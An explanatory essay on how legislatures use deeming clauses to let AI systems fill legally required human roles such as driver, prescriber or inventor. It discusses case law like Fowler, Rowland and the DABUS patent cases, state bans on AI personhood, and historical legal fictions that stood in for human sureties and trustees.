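# What Happens When Law Deems an AI System to Satisfy a Human Role Requirement

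## Human role requirements and how a law can deem them met

A human role requirement is a legal rule that requires a human, or a human with a certain office or licence, to do or oversee something. For example, a car must have a driver, and a prescription must have a prescriber. Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, groups the American examples by what the human must do: hold a licence, be present (freight trains carry two crew members), issue the final decision, stay at the controls, or bear responsibility, as a corporate officer does by certifying a regulatory filing. Rinehart writes that around a fifth of all jobs require formal certification.

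Legislators wrote many of these rules when no machine could do the work, so they had no reason to say why the worker had to be human. Once an AI system can do the work, a legislature may keep the rule, repeal it, or declare that the system meets it. It usually makes such a declaration through a deeming clause, a provision that treats something as true for stated legal purposes whether or not it is true in fact. The clause can be a single sentence, but a driver has duties besides driving, such as stopping to help after a crash, and a sentence about who counts as the driver may leave unclear what happens to those duties.

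### What the human is there for

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine reasons for including people in automated decisions, from correcting errors to preserving jobs, and complain that policymakers rarely say which one they have in mind. Six functions matter most when a machine is about to take over a role.

The simplest function of a human role requirement is to get a task done, such as steering a car. Another is to have someone exercise judgment, which goes beyond completing the task. A program may estimate the risk of an operation on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion, but a physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness will set the estimate aside. California's AB 1979 protects this function directly. Under the April version, as summarised by the California Legislature (2026), a licensed professional must exercise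 independent judgment when approving a clinical decision based on the output of decision-support software. The governor has since signed the bill, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an article on the physician Azra Bihorac's site.

A human in the role also gives the law someone to punish. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died, after a confusing navigation system had let steering control pass between stations unnoticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. Crootof and colleagues treat the case as a warning. Scholars call the captain's position a "moral crumple zone", meaning the human nearest the machine absorbs blame for failures of the whole system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also criticizes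 scapegoating people for failures beyond their control. Removing the captain would prevent the law from punishing the wrong person, but it would leave no human in the role to punish.

Humans also produce evidence. A court can question a clinician about what she saw and why she acted, and the Mississippi Legislature's *House Bill 1717* (2026), as introduced, would require tamper-resistant logs identifying the clinician who reviewed an AI system's output. Humans can also refuse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile warning to be a false alarm instead of following procedure and notifying the leadership. Designers can build refusals into software, as *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out, though people disagree about which orders it should refuse. Unlike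 Petrov's refusal, a built-in one is chosen beforehand, and whoever controls the system may be able to remove it.

Human role requirements also limit scale, which is their easiest function to miss. A rule that a doctor must sign each prescription caps how many one office can issue in a day, although no legislator wrote a cap. Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), observes that an AI agent can affect more people's health in a day than any licensed clinician, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) reports. The limit also matters in government, where mass enforcement of a law has always needed many officials, any of whom might refuse. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that enforcement by AI agents could give unprecedented legal power to whoever controls them.

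One person used to perform all six functions, so a law that required "a driver" secured all of them. An AI system may supply the first and only part of the rest. There are some purposes it cannot serve at all. If a rule exists so that a person facing a grave decision has it made by another person, no improvement in the software can achieve that, and a legislature that deems the rule satisfied has given up the rule's purpose.

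### Why legislators want such clauses, and why others resist

The first argument in favour is usually access to care. In *The AI Clinical Services Act*, the Cicero Institute cites strained rural hospitals and months-long waits for specialists to support its model bill, which would license companies to deliver care through AI. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), a medical-journal article that the organisation IOMC reposted, likewise starts from a shrinking supply of physicians and growing demand for them. The Cicero Institute's memo on the model bill, *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), explains that permission alone would not be enough because unlicensed AI services have no mechanism for reimbursement, so they must charge patients cash or be sold to existing providers as an aid.

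The proponents' next arguments are about cost and speed. Crootof and colleagues note that copying a cancer-diagnosis program a thousand times is cheaper than training a thousand oncologists, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that a human check on every decision would slow the technology drastically. Some of the proponents' best examples concern human inconsistency. One study that Crootof and colleagues cite found that juvenile court judges gave higher sentences, on average, in the week after the local university unexpectedly lost a football game. A fixed scoring formula would not do that, but a language model is less reliably consistent, since it can answer the same question differently on two occasions. As for performance, if a system becomes better than the people it replaces, a rule that keeps them in charge will lead to avoidable deaths or financial losses.

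The professions resist laws that would let AI fill their roles, and they have an interest in doing so. The American Medical Association (AMA) holds that physicians must remain in the loop and cannot be replaced, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), submitted to the AMA, sought model legislation to stop AI "providers" from getting independent licences. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) observes that the Cicero bill condemns the economic interests of the traditional professions while its cap on damages serves those of AI companies. Opposition also comes from outside the professions, including from the seven US states that ban AI therapy chatbots, according to Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026).

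The stronger objections concern decisions that no human reviews. Michigan ran a system that accused people of unemployment fraud and began taking their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93 percent of its findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human had reviewed the accusation. Both sides can use these figures, because human review seems to have made a large difference but still left many errors. The two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways. Some researchers now call the human in the loop "procedural theater", according to the Social Science Research Council's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*. If that is right, deeming the human present gives up less protection than it seems to.

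*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that competition from more automated rivals may force companies to replace people they would prefer to keep, and that law is a key way to sustain a commitment to human participation under that pressure. On this view, a deeming clause lifts the requirement for firms that want to automate and soon leaves the others little choice but to follow.

### How deeming clauses work

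In *R. v. Verrette* (1978), the Supreme Court of Canada defined a deeming provision as a statutory fiction that "implicitly admits that a thing is not what it is deemed to be" but requires the law to treat it as that thing for a particular purpose. Allard (2020) reproduces this much-quoted definition in *Deeming Provisions in Federal Legislative Texts*. More generally, a legal fiction is an assumption that is known to be false, or whose truth doesn't matter, and that the law adopts to reach a legal result.

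Laws typically create this kind of fiction with the words "deemed", "taken to be", "considered" or "treated as". But "deem" also has other uses. Department of Justice Canada's *Deem*, a guide for drafters that counts about 4,600 uses of the word in federal statutes, lists several. A law that lets officials do what they "deem" necessary gives them discretion and creates no fiction. In other provisions, the word creates a presumption, which evidence may be able to overturn.

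"Includes" is used in definitions, and it can have a broader effect. Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions* explains that a definition applies to a term throughout the statute and, unless the legislature shows a contrary intention, in other enactments on the same subject. So a drafter who writes that "driver" includes an automated system changes every provision that uses the word, including ones nobody considered.

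Even a routine deeming clause can lead to a dispute about its consequences. An Oregon statute said that each roll of microfilm "shall be deemed a book or volume", and a litigant argued that each roll must therefore carry a book or volume number. The Court of Appeals of Oregon (1973) disagreed because the numbering rule was a separate matter, even though the roll counted as a book.

A legislature that wants an AI system to fill a human role can choose among six techniques:

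1. Declare the requirement satisfied. Article 34bis of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic deems the rule that every moving vehicle has a driver to be satisfied while the vehicle uses a compliant automated driving system.
2. Declare the machine the role-holder. Florida's traffic law deems an automated driving system, when engaged, to be the vehicle's operator.
3. Attribute the machine's act to a person or office. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act takes the minister to have made a decision that a computer program made.
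4. Widen the definition of the role. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in January 2025, would make the practitioners who may prescribe a drug include AI.
5. Exempt automated acts. US tax law requires a supervisor's written approval for many penalties, but exempts those that a computer calculates automatically.
6. License the company that runs the system. Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766*, a 2026 version of the Cicero bill that did not pass, would have licensed a "corporate or legal entity" to operate clinical AI.

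These approaches have quite different legal effects. If a clause only deems the driver requirement satisfied, the car still has no driver, and other rules addressed to "the driver" apply to no one. Naming the machine as operator gives those rules something to apply to, but a machine cannot pay a fine. An attribution clause, like the Australian one, treats a real person as having made the decision, though that person may know nothing about it. Exemption needs no fiction, because Congress simply doesn't require a supervisor to approve the automatic penalty. Licensing need not involve a fiction either, since the company does hold the licence, but one may arise later, when a rule written for a doctor's conduct has to be applied to a corporation's.

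### Why the AI system does not become a legal person

*Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) defines legal personhood as the capacity to bear rights and duties within a legal system. Human beings (natural persons) have it, as do companies and, in New Zealand, the Whanganui River. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) likewise says that fictional legal persons, unlike objects, can hold rights and duties.

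None of the six techniques gives an AI system that capacity. A system can satisfy a requirement without acquiring rights, just as a smoke alarm can meet a building code. Attribution and company licensing both rely on someone who is already a legal person. An exemption confers no status, and a wider definition of "practitioner" can let software prescribe but doesn't let it own property or defend a lawsuit. The Florida clause comes closest because the law places duties on an "operator", but it applies only for the purposes of the state's traffic chapter. Outside that chapter, the system remains someone's property.

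Baeyaert insists on separating personhood from liability, because doctrines such as strict liability (liability without fault) and vicarious liability (liability for another's act) can make people or companies pay for harm without changing the machine's legal status. Proposals to trace responsibility can also work without AI personhood. For example, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry that would link each AI agent to an identified legal person.

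One worry about AI personhood does apply to deeming clauses, however. Baeyaert fears that developers could escape blame by shifting it onto a legally recognised machine. A deeming clause can have much the same effect by accident if it places a duty on a system that cannot bear one and leaves out the deployer, the person or company that put the system to use.

### The duty table

A duty table can help identify such accidents before they happen. It lists every duty attached to a human role and records what happens to each when an AI system fills the role. A duty is kept if the human or office that owed it still owes it, moved if it now falls on someone else, such as the deployer, and lost if it falls on no one. The list has to draw on more than the statute that creates the role, because licensing rules, criminal law and court decisions also add duties.

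A few lines for a physician show the method, using the American Legislative Exchange Council's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft model bill closely related to Cicero's.

| Physician's duty | Who owes it under the draft | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Decide independently when software only gives advice | The same clinician | Kept |
| Meet the standard of care, when the AI is fully autonomous | The licensed company, which can lose its licence | Moved |
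| Certify reports to the regulator | A named human official of the company | Moved |
| Consider each patient's case before prescribing, when the AI is fully autonomous | No one | Lost |

Losing a duty is not always a defect, because a legislature may decide that nobody needs to consider each case if the system prescribes well. The table only requires the legislature to make that decision openly. Keeping a duty can also be a problem, because a human may still owe it after losing any power to perform it, which is how moral crumple zones arise. Each entry therefore needs a check on whether the person named can do what the duty demands. The AMA's October 2026 brief on liability, quoted in Nonalgorithmic, offers a workable test, which is that accountability should follow "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm."

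A duty table resembles the accountability matrices that *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes for drone swarms, which link a swarm's actions to engineers, operators, commanders and organisations. But a duty table starts from the human's duties rather than the machine's actions, so it also includes duties that correspond to no machine action, such as a driver's duty to help an injured stranger.

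Some entries will fit none of the three labels because the text does not settle them. Workman (2026) points out in *Automating Licensed Professions* that the Healthy Technology Act does not specify what would happen if the AI prescribed wrongly. The duty to prescribe carefully is not necessarily lost, since existing negligence or product liability law might place it on the manufacturer or the clinic. A court would have to decide which, starting from the words of the clause.

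## How courts read deeming clauses, and what they do without one

The Oregon court was deciding how far a legal fiction reaches when it held that a roll of microfilm could count as a book without carrying a volume number. Most deeming clauses eventually raise that question, because legislators rarely list every consequence they want. British judges have developed rules for answering it, which the UK Supreme Court collected in *Fowler v Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2020), a case about a diver's tax bill.

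### Four rules for a fiction

Martin Fowler lived in South Africa and worked as a diver in the waters of the UK continental shelf. The judges assumed for the purposes of the appeal that he was an employee. A treaty lets Britain tax wages that a South African resident earns there, but only South Africa may tax the profits of a South African business unless the business has a permanent base in Britain. British tax law treats employed seabed divers as carrying on a trade. Fowler argued that this fiction turned his wages into business profits under the treaty, so Britain could not tax them.

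Lord Briggs, writing for all five judges, set out guidance that amounts to four steps:

1. Find out, mainly from the statute's wording, what the fiction is for and whose dealings it governs.
2. Apply it that far, and stop where the effects would clearly fall outside its purpose.
3. Within those limits, accept whatever would inevitably follow if the fiction were true.
4. Avoid unjust, absurd or anomalous results, unless clear language compels them.

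Fowler lost partly because of the deeming clause's purpose. A tribunal had found that Parliament created the fiction because these divers commonly paid their own costs and deserved the more generous expense rules for the self-employed. The fiction therefore governed how Britain taxed a diver's wages, not which country could tax them. The clause's wording also supported this reading. It used "employment" and "trade" in their ordinary senses and required the tax authority to treat the divers' employment as a trade. Since it gave neither word a new meaning, it did not change what they meant in the treaty, which takes its terms from British tax law.

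The rule about inevitable consequences goes back to *East End Dwellings Co Ltd v Finsbury Borough Council* (1952). A statute required valuers to imagine that a war-damaged block of flats had been rebuilt, and the House of Lords had to decide whether rent control would have applied to the imaginary building. Lord Asquith held that the imaginary flats would not have been limited to the 1939 level of rents, because real new flats would not have been. He reasoned that people required by statute to imagine something must not let their imagination "boggle" at the inevitable corollaries.

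These rules can conflict, as Lord Briggs admitted. In Fowler, a majority of the Court of Appeal followed every corollary and reasoned that if the diver had a trade, it was the only source of his income and had to count as a trade under the treaty. The Supreme Court followed the corollaries only as far as the clause's purpose required. The two courts applied the same guidance to the same sentence and reached opposite results, so the rules are more useful for organising an argument than for predicting the outcome.

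Courts elsewhere emphasize different points. In *Commissioner of Taxation v Comber* (1986), Justice Fisher of the Federal Court of Australia held that judges should construe deeming provisions strictly and that extending one by implication is improper. His approach allows fewer corollaries than Lord Asquith's. In *Verrette*, the case that supplied the definition of a deeming provision, the Supreme Court of Canada stressed that a word keeps its ordinary meaning alongside the fictional one. A criminal statute deemed people nude if their clothing offended public decency. The court ruled that a dancer who wore nothing was still nude in the ordinary sense, whether or not he offended anyone.

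Suppose a statute deemed an AI system to be a practitioner for the purpose of prescribing drugs. Human doctors would remain practitioners, as *Verrette* implies. A pharmacist who filled one of the system's prescriptions would be acting lawfully, since that is an inevitable effect of a valid prescription. The system could not vote in medical board elections, because they have nothing to do with prescribing. A duty such as examining the patient first is harder to settle. A British judge might call the duty an inevitable part of being a prescriber and look for a way the system or its deployer could perform it, or might call it absurd for software that cannot physically examine anyone. A judge who followed *Comber* would look for express words extending the duty to the system and might find none. Nobody would then owe the duty, even though the legislature never decided to drop it.

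### Whether evidence can defeat the clause

Some deeming clauses are conclusive, so no evidence about the true facts can displace them. The clause in *Fowler* applies only to divers who really are employees, so proving that a diver is an employee would not defeat it. Other clauses are rebuttable. The UK's Interpretation Act 1978 deems a properly posted letter to have arrived when the ordinary post would have delivered it, "unless the contrary is proved". This presumption leaves the addressee to produce the evidence, and showing that the letter came late defeats it.

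Legislators don't always make clear whether a deeming clause is conclusive or rebuttable. A clause that deems an AI system to be a driver or a doctor has to be conclusive, because otherwise anyone could rebut it by pointing out that the system is a machine. Clauses about conduct are harder to classify. If a law deemed a certified system to have exercised reasonable care, a conclusive reading would end an injured patient's claim of carelessness, while a rebuttable one would let her prove what went wrong. She would have good reason to argue that legislators would have used plainer words if they had meant to abolish her claim.

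Context, rather than evidence, can also prevent some deeming clauses from applying. Florida's law deems an engaged automated driving system to be the operator "unless the context otherwise requires". An American case about prisoners and tobacco shows how much such a qualifier can matter.

### A general definition that did not fit

In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), the US Supreme Court decided whether an organisation could use a rule written around human traits. A council representing California prisoners wanted to sue because the prison had stopped giving free tobacco to inmates with no money. It asked to proceed without paying court fees in advance, which federal law allows for a "person" who swears that they are unable to pay. The Dictionary Act, a general statute, defines "person" to include associations "unless the context indicates otherwise". This definition supported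 the council's request, but the Court ruled against it by five votes to four.

Justice Souter's majority opinion relied on four clues that Congress had only humans in mind:

- The court "may" find a lawyer for the applicant, which implies that some applicants will represent themselves. Organisations generally cannot.
- The statute refers to the applicant's poverty, which in its primary sense is a human condition.
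- The applicant must swear an affidavit, and an organisation cannot take an oath.
- The usual test of inability to pay is whether the applicant could still afford the necessities of life. An association has no use for food, and the statute contains no other test.

An officer can swear an oath on an organisation's behalf, and courts often accept this. But the majority thought the oath could not fully deter lying when the applicant was an artificial entity. Prosecutors could still charge the officer with perjury, but the majority dismissed this as a "second-best" solution because the law does not normally assume that punishing individual agents is enough to deter a corporation. The same objection applies to any scheme in which a human signs for an AI system.

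The majority held that a poor fit was enough to exclude the council. It did not require an absurd result, because courts avoid absurd results anyway and the qualifier would then have added nothing. It also observed that "indicates" is easier to satisfy than "requires" would be. Florida's clause uses "requires", so a party who wants to escape it will probably need a stronger argument than the prison officers had. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that the majority was drawing conclusions from what Congress had left unsaid, and the close vote suggests that another court could weigh similar clues differently.

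The Supreme Court has sometimes read "person" broadly despite equally awkward wording. In *Wilson v. Omaha Indian Tribe* (1979), it held that a law placing the burden of proof on a "white person" in land disputes with Native Americans also covered corporations. In *United States v. A & P Trucking Co.* (1958), it let the government prosecute partnerships under trucking laws. A narrow reading would have defeated the purpose of those statutes, whereas the fee waiver could still help poor individuals without covering organisations. Both broad readings also placed burdens on organisations. An AI system trying to fill a human role is in a weaker position than the prisoners' council, because the Dictionary Act's list includes companies and associations but no machines.

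### A machine named as inventor

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested what happens when there is no helpful definition. He filed patent applications around the world naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of, among other things, a container with a fractal surface. Patent offices normally require applicants to name an inventor, and Thaler insisted that he was not the inventor.

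In *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021), Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia overturned the patent office's refusal of an application that named an AI system as inventor. The Patents Act did not define "inventor", and Beach treated the word as an agent noun, a word for whoever or whatever performs an action. "Computer" once meant a person who calculated and now means a machine, and he thought "inventor" could widen in the same way. He also said the office had confused who can own a patent with who can invent. Only a legal person can own a patent, but it doesn't follow that only a legal person can invent. If the office were right, an invention with no human inventor could never be patented, however novel and useful, and Beach considered that contrary to the Act's stated aim of promoting innovation.

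The weak point was how Thaler came to own the invention. Under section 15 of the Act, a patent may go to the inventor, to someone entitled to have the patent assigned to them, to someone who derives title from either of these, or to the legal representative of someone who has died. DABUS could not receive a patent because it was not a person, and it could not assign one because it had no legal capacity to transfer property. Thaler replied that the owner of a fruit tree owns the fruit, and Beach accepted a similar comparison with the offspring of animals. According to the Federal Court of Australia's later summary on appeal, the patent office answered that the owner of a tree owns the fruit automatically, without any transfer, and so does not "derive" title from the tree.

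Five judges of the same court reversed Beach in April 2022. Mallesons' *DABUS is not coming for now* reports that they held that only a natural person can be an inventor under the Act and that every other route to a patent depends on identifying one. Bird & Bird's *Australian court overturns finding that AI systems can be an inventor* quotes their central reasoning that the law of entitlement presupposes an invention "arising from the mind of a natural person or persons". Australia's highest court refused Thaler leave to appeal that November.

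The American case was easier because the US Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the word means a human being, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The UK Supreme Court also ruled against Thaler in December 2023. It rejected the fruit-tree argument, reasoning that rules about the produce of physical property do not apply to inventions. But it remarked that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool. CommBar Matters' *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* notes that his one early success was in South Africa, where the patent office does not examine whether an invention deserves a patent.

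Later decisions have made it easier to comply by naming a human. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice confirmed that an inventor must be a natural person, but accepted a form that named Thaler and added that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. The US patent office issued guidance in November 2025 that treats AI systems as tools and applies the ordinary test of whether a human conceived the invention. When no human did, an applicant can still get the form accepted by naming the person who ran the system, but a US patent that names the wrong inventor may be invalid. By keeping the human role requirement, the courts have given applicants a reason to overstate what the human did.

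### The argument for reading the words broadly

Beach's ruling is the best judicial case for simply reading a role word to include machines, and legal theory offers it some support. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes the "orthodox" theory as dominant. Under that theory, anything that has rights or duties is a legal person, including ships and municipalities. Company law has relied on a fiction of this kind for centuries. If "person" can cover a ship, its ordinary meaning is not a major obstacle to covering software.

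When a machine takes the human's place throughout a statute, some surrounding provision usually requires it to do something it legally cannot. The prisoners' council could not swear an oath, and DABUS could not transfer a patent. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) describes a similar failure when the Nonhuman Rights Project asked New York courts to free two captive chimpanzees as "persons". The project presented evidence that chimpanzees are self-aware, plan and communicate, but an appellate court replied that these abilities do not make a chimpanzee capable of bearing legal duties or answering for its actions. The orthodox theory cannot solve this problem, because it makes personhood depend on rights and duties that somebody else must first confer.

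Beach answered that the inventor in his case had no duties, since Thaler would own the patent and deal with the office. That is a fair reply, and it suggests that a broad reading is most likely to succeed when a word describes only what produces a result and no other provision depends on who that is. A rule that a "meter reader" must record a household's gas use each month may require only a number from the reader, but few professional roles are like that. Even the word "decision" can imply a human mind, as an Australian court held in *Pintarich* (2018), a case about a computer-generated tax letter.

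Judges who refuse a broad reading often add that the legislature should settle the matter. Liebman thinks they should be slower to defer, because courts have traditionally decided questions of personhood through common law and the recent statutes are based on misinformation. The sponsor of Idaho's law, for example, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights and brothels staffed by robots. But poor legislative debate is a weak reason for courts to let software prescribe or certify. A judge can declare that "practitioner" includes an AI system, but is poorly placed to write the insurance, record-keeping and disciplinary rules that this would require.

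### Statutes that close the door

Company law has some of the clearest rules excluding AI systems from human roles. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, every director of a corporation must be a natural person. Australia requires directors to be individuals aged at least 18. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person. Other companies can hold the remaining seats, but software cannot because it is not a legal person. These rules ensure that a human owes the director's duties, but they do not stop a board from following an AI system's advice on everything.

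American states have begun to pass wider exclusions. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in 12 states since 2022 and four that became law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. They differ more than the count suggests:

| State | What the law does |
|---|---|
| Idaho (2022) | Forbids granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" |
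| North Dakota (2023) | Gives a general definition of "person", after legislators removed an express ban |
| Utah (2024) | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI and many other things |
| Tennessee (2026) | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the word "person" in state statutes |

Liebman does not count North Dakota's law as a ban, for the reason given in the table. Tennessee's bill also became narrower before it passed. The version summarised in LegiList's *SB 837* covered "life", "natural person" and "person", but the enacted law covers only "person", according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. The bill's sponsors had pointed to AI chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office in the Tennessee House Republicans' statement *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

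The Missouri House's *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act* went furthest. It would have declared AI systems nonsentient "for all purposes under state law" and voided any appointment of one as an officer, director, manager or "similar role" in any legal entity. The ban would therefore have covered chief executives and partnership managers as well as board members. The declaration of nonsentience is itself a deeming clause, because it would have legal effect whether or not it was true. Tony Rost makes a related complaint in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), that a law declaring AI nonconscious would have the same wording whether it was right or wrong, and that none of these bills has an expiry date that would force legislators to look again.

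The Missouri bill's responsibility provisions were less strict than its title suggested. The bill would have voided any attempt to blame an AI system alone and kept liability with humans and companies. But a developer or deployer that followed an approved risk-management standard would have avoided criminal liability and punitive damages, even for gross negligence. One passage also provided, apparently by mistake, that a developer's wrongdoing would not make it liable, and a court would have had to apply the rule against absurd results to correct this.

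The bill won committee votes of 10–0 and 9–0 but died when the legislature adjourned in May 2026, according to Ungovr, which attributes the failure of Missouri's broader AI bills partly to federal pressure on states not to regulate. A 2025 version had also failed, so another attempt would need a new bill. Oklahoma's House passed a similar measure 94–2, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) indicates that it did not become law, and its sponsor hopes to revive some of his ideas. Ohio's House Bill 469 was still pending in June 2026. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel is planning a bill to stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. The Nonhuman Rights Project is challenging Utah's law in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers.

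AI Frontiers expects the enacted laws to have little immediate effect, since AI systems have no legal rights to lose. The laws mainly stop judges from adopting a broad reading, which judges have mostly refused to do anyway. They are less of an obstacle to a legislature that wants to deem an AI system a driver or a prescriber. A deeming clause gives the system a role but not personhood, so it should not breach Utah's ban. It could also coexist with Tennessee's definition because, as the majority in *Rowland* observed, courts prefer a specific definition to a general one.

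A deeming clause could face more difficulty in Idaho, where the ban on AI personhood applies "notwithstanding any other provisions of law", according to the text reproduced in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*. Liebman describes a rival to the orthodox theory, the "bundle" theory, under which personhood is a cluster of particular rights and duties. An opponent could use it to argue that a clause giving software enough of a doctor's powers and duties grants personhood without using the word. An Idaho drafter could reduce that risk by placing the duties on the company that deploys the system.

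## Earlier fictions that filled a human role

Placing a human's duties on a company is an old technique, but English courts had older ones. For centuries, they let two imaginary men and a court employee who owned no land stand in for people who could pay. These practices are old enough that we can see what happened to the duties.

### Sureties who did not exist

A plaintiff in the English royal courts traditionally began by buying a writ, a sealed letter ordering the sheriff to act against the defendant. The plaintiff also had to provide pledges, people who would answer for him if he sued without good cause or abandoned the case. He would then owe the Crown a fine for making a false accusation, and the Crown could also collect it from the pledges. The pledges presumably screened claims too, since few people would risk their own money on a neighbour's hopeless lawsuit.

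By the eighteenth century, naming pledges was a formality. *Blackstone's Commentaries*, the leading account of English law at the time, reports that the official record always named the same two fictitious pledges, John Doe and Richard Roe. The wording of judgments still provided for the fine, so the duty to answer for a bad claim survived on paper, but no real person guaranteed it.

A rule on legal costs partly replaced the protection that real pledges had given. By the early seventeenth century, most plaintiffs who lost had to pay the defendant's costs, so a bad claim still carried a risk. But a plaintiff with no money had little to lose, and a solvent pledge mattered most in that case. Dropping the pledges also helped poor plaintiffs with good claims, who no longer needed richer friends to act as pledges. The fiction meant that nobody had to decide whether this benefit was worth the lost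 protection.

Blackstone generally liked procedural fictions, including one used when a plaintiff sued in Oxfordshire but the defendant lived in Berkshire. Strictly, the Oxfordshire sheriff had to look for the defendant and report failure before the court could send a writ to Berkshire. Lawyers skipped the search and obtained a Berkshire writ that referred to an earlier Oxfordshire writ, which no court had issued. Blackstone called this fiction "beneficial to all parties", and he had a point, because a search in the wrong county protected nobody. Inventing a pledge did remove a protection, because a real pledge could have paid.

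Lawyers also began some cases without the original writ. If anyone demanded it, they drew one up later to give the proceedings what Blackstone called "a colour of regularity". American mortgage companies similarly mass-signed foreclosure affidavits to supply the paperwork that courts expected.

### A guarantor with no land

The common recovery was a staged lawsuit that let landowners escape an entail. An entail reserved land for each generation of the holder's descendants. A statute of 1285 prevented the current holder from selling the land in a way that would bind those descendants. By the late fifteenth century, lawyers had found a way around the statute using the rules on guarantors. Someone who had guaranteed a landowner's title had to defend it in court and, if the defence failed, give the landowner other land of equal value.

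In the usual textbook example, Edwards holds entailed land and wants Golding to have it outright. The case went like this:

1. Golding sues Edwards, falsely claiming that the land is rightfully his.
2. Edwards calls on Jacob Morland, who supposedly guaranteed the title, to defend it.
3. Morland comes to court and accepts the role. Golding asks for permission to talk to him privately.
4. Golding returns and Morland does not, so the court awards Golding the land.
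5. The court orders Morland to give Edwards land of equal value, which would pass to the heirs in place of what they had lost.

Morland was usually the court's crier, the official who made announcements, and he played the same part in case after case. The heirs' loss of the estate was justified on the theory that they had swapped it for another, but Morland had no land to give, so he could never satisfy their claim against him. Golding could then keep the land, sell it, or return it to Edwards free of the entail.

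Unlike Doe and Roe, the crier was a real human who attended court and spoke his lines. But he performed neither of a guarantor's duties, because he deliberately abandoned the defence and could not pay. He would still have satisfied a rule that only required a human in the role.

Judges tolerated the fiction because many people disliked entails. A family could not easily sell entailed land to pay debts or provide for younger children, and Parliament had left the 1285 statute in place. Future heirs lost the most, but they could not object because many of them were not yet born.

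The Fines and Recoveries Act 1833 abolished the common recovery, and with it the man whose part in the staged lawsuit was only a pretence. A holder could now end an entail by signing a deed and enrolling it with the Court of Chancery within six months. The Act did not restore the heirs' compensation, but it kept one real safeguard. Often a father held the land for life and his son held the entail that would follow. A recovery had needed the father's cooperation, because the lawsuit had to be against the person in possession. The Act replaced this technical obstacle with an explicit requirement for the consent of a "protector", usually the person with the life interest. Without that consent, the son could cut off his own descendants but not the other relatives who were next in line.

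### A company in place of the second trustee

A trustee legally owns property but must use it for someone else, the beneficiary. A dishonest trustee can therefore sell the property and keep the money. Walker (2006), in *Fraud, Fault and Fiduciary Liability*, describes a Victorian example. After a quarrel, a Mr Addy agreed to give his brother-in-law, Mr Barnes, sole control of a fund for Barnes's wife and children. Addy's solicitor advised against it, and Barnes's solicitor wrote to warn Mrs Barnes, who dismissed the warning. Barnes received the fund's government stock on 31 March 1857. He sold it the next day, put the money into his business, and was bankrupt within a year.

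A second trustee might have refused to sign, and English law now requires one for many sales of trust land. Under the Law of Property Act 1925, the buyer must pay the money to at least two trustees, unless the trustee is a trust corporation. HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 24* explains that once the buyer has done so, the beneficiaries have a claim to the money instead of the land. The registry puts a restriction on the title to stop a sole trustee from selling alone, with the same exception for trust corporations. Section 14 of the *Trustee Act 1925* likewise prevents a sole human trustee from giving a valid receipt for the proceeds. But it lets a sole trustee give a receipt for shares and other securities, so the receipt rule would not have stopped Barnes.

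Parliament wrote an exception to the two-trustee requirement rather than deeming a company to be two people. The only fiction was the familiar one that a company is a person. Other rules then had to serve the purpose that a second trustee would have served.

The main protection for beneficiaries was a capital requirement. Under the *Trustee Act 1925*, a company can become a trust corporation if a court appoints it to a particular trust or if it meets a general test in regulations. *The Public Trustee Rules, 1912*, as amended in 1926, required an ordinary limited company to have at least £250,000 in issued capital, of which shareholders had paid at least £100,000 in cash, so that beneficiaries would have someone worth suing. However, the test measures what shareholders once paid in, which the company may since have lost, and it is the same whether the company has one trust or thousands. *The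 Public Trustee (Custodian Trustee) Rules 1975* repeated the 1926 figures even though prices had risen several-fold.

The oversight rules were strictest for the Public Trustee, a government office that can also act alone. Under the 1912 rules, at least two people had to sign every cheque on trust money and every order to withdraw securities from the bank, so a second human was again involved, this time as a colleague. The Treasury could require staff to give financial security for their honesty, and it appointed the auditors. The same rules did not require private trust companies to use two signatures, although a trustee or beneficiary could apply for an investigation and audit of a trust's accounts.

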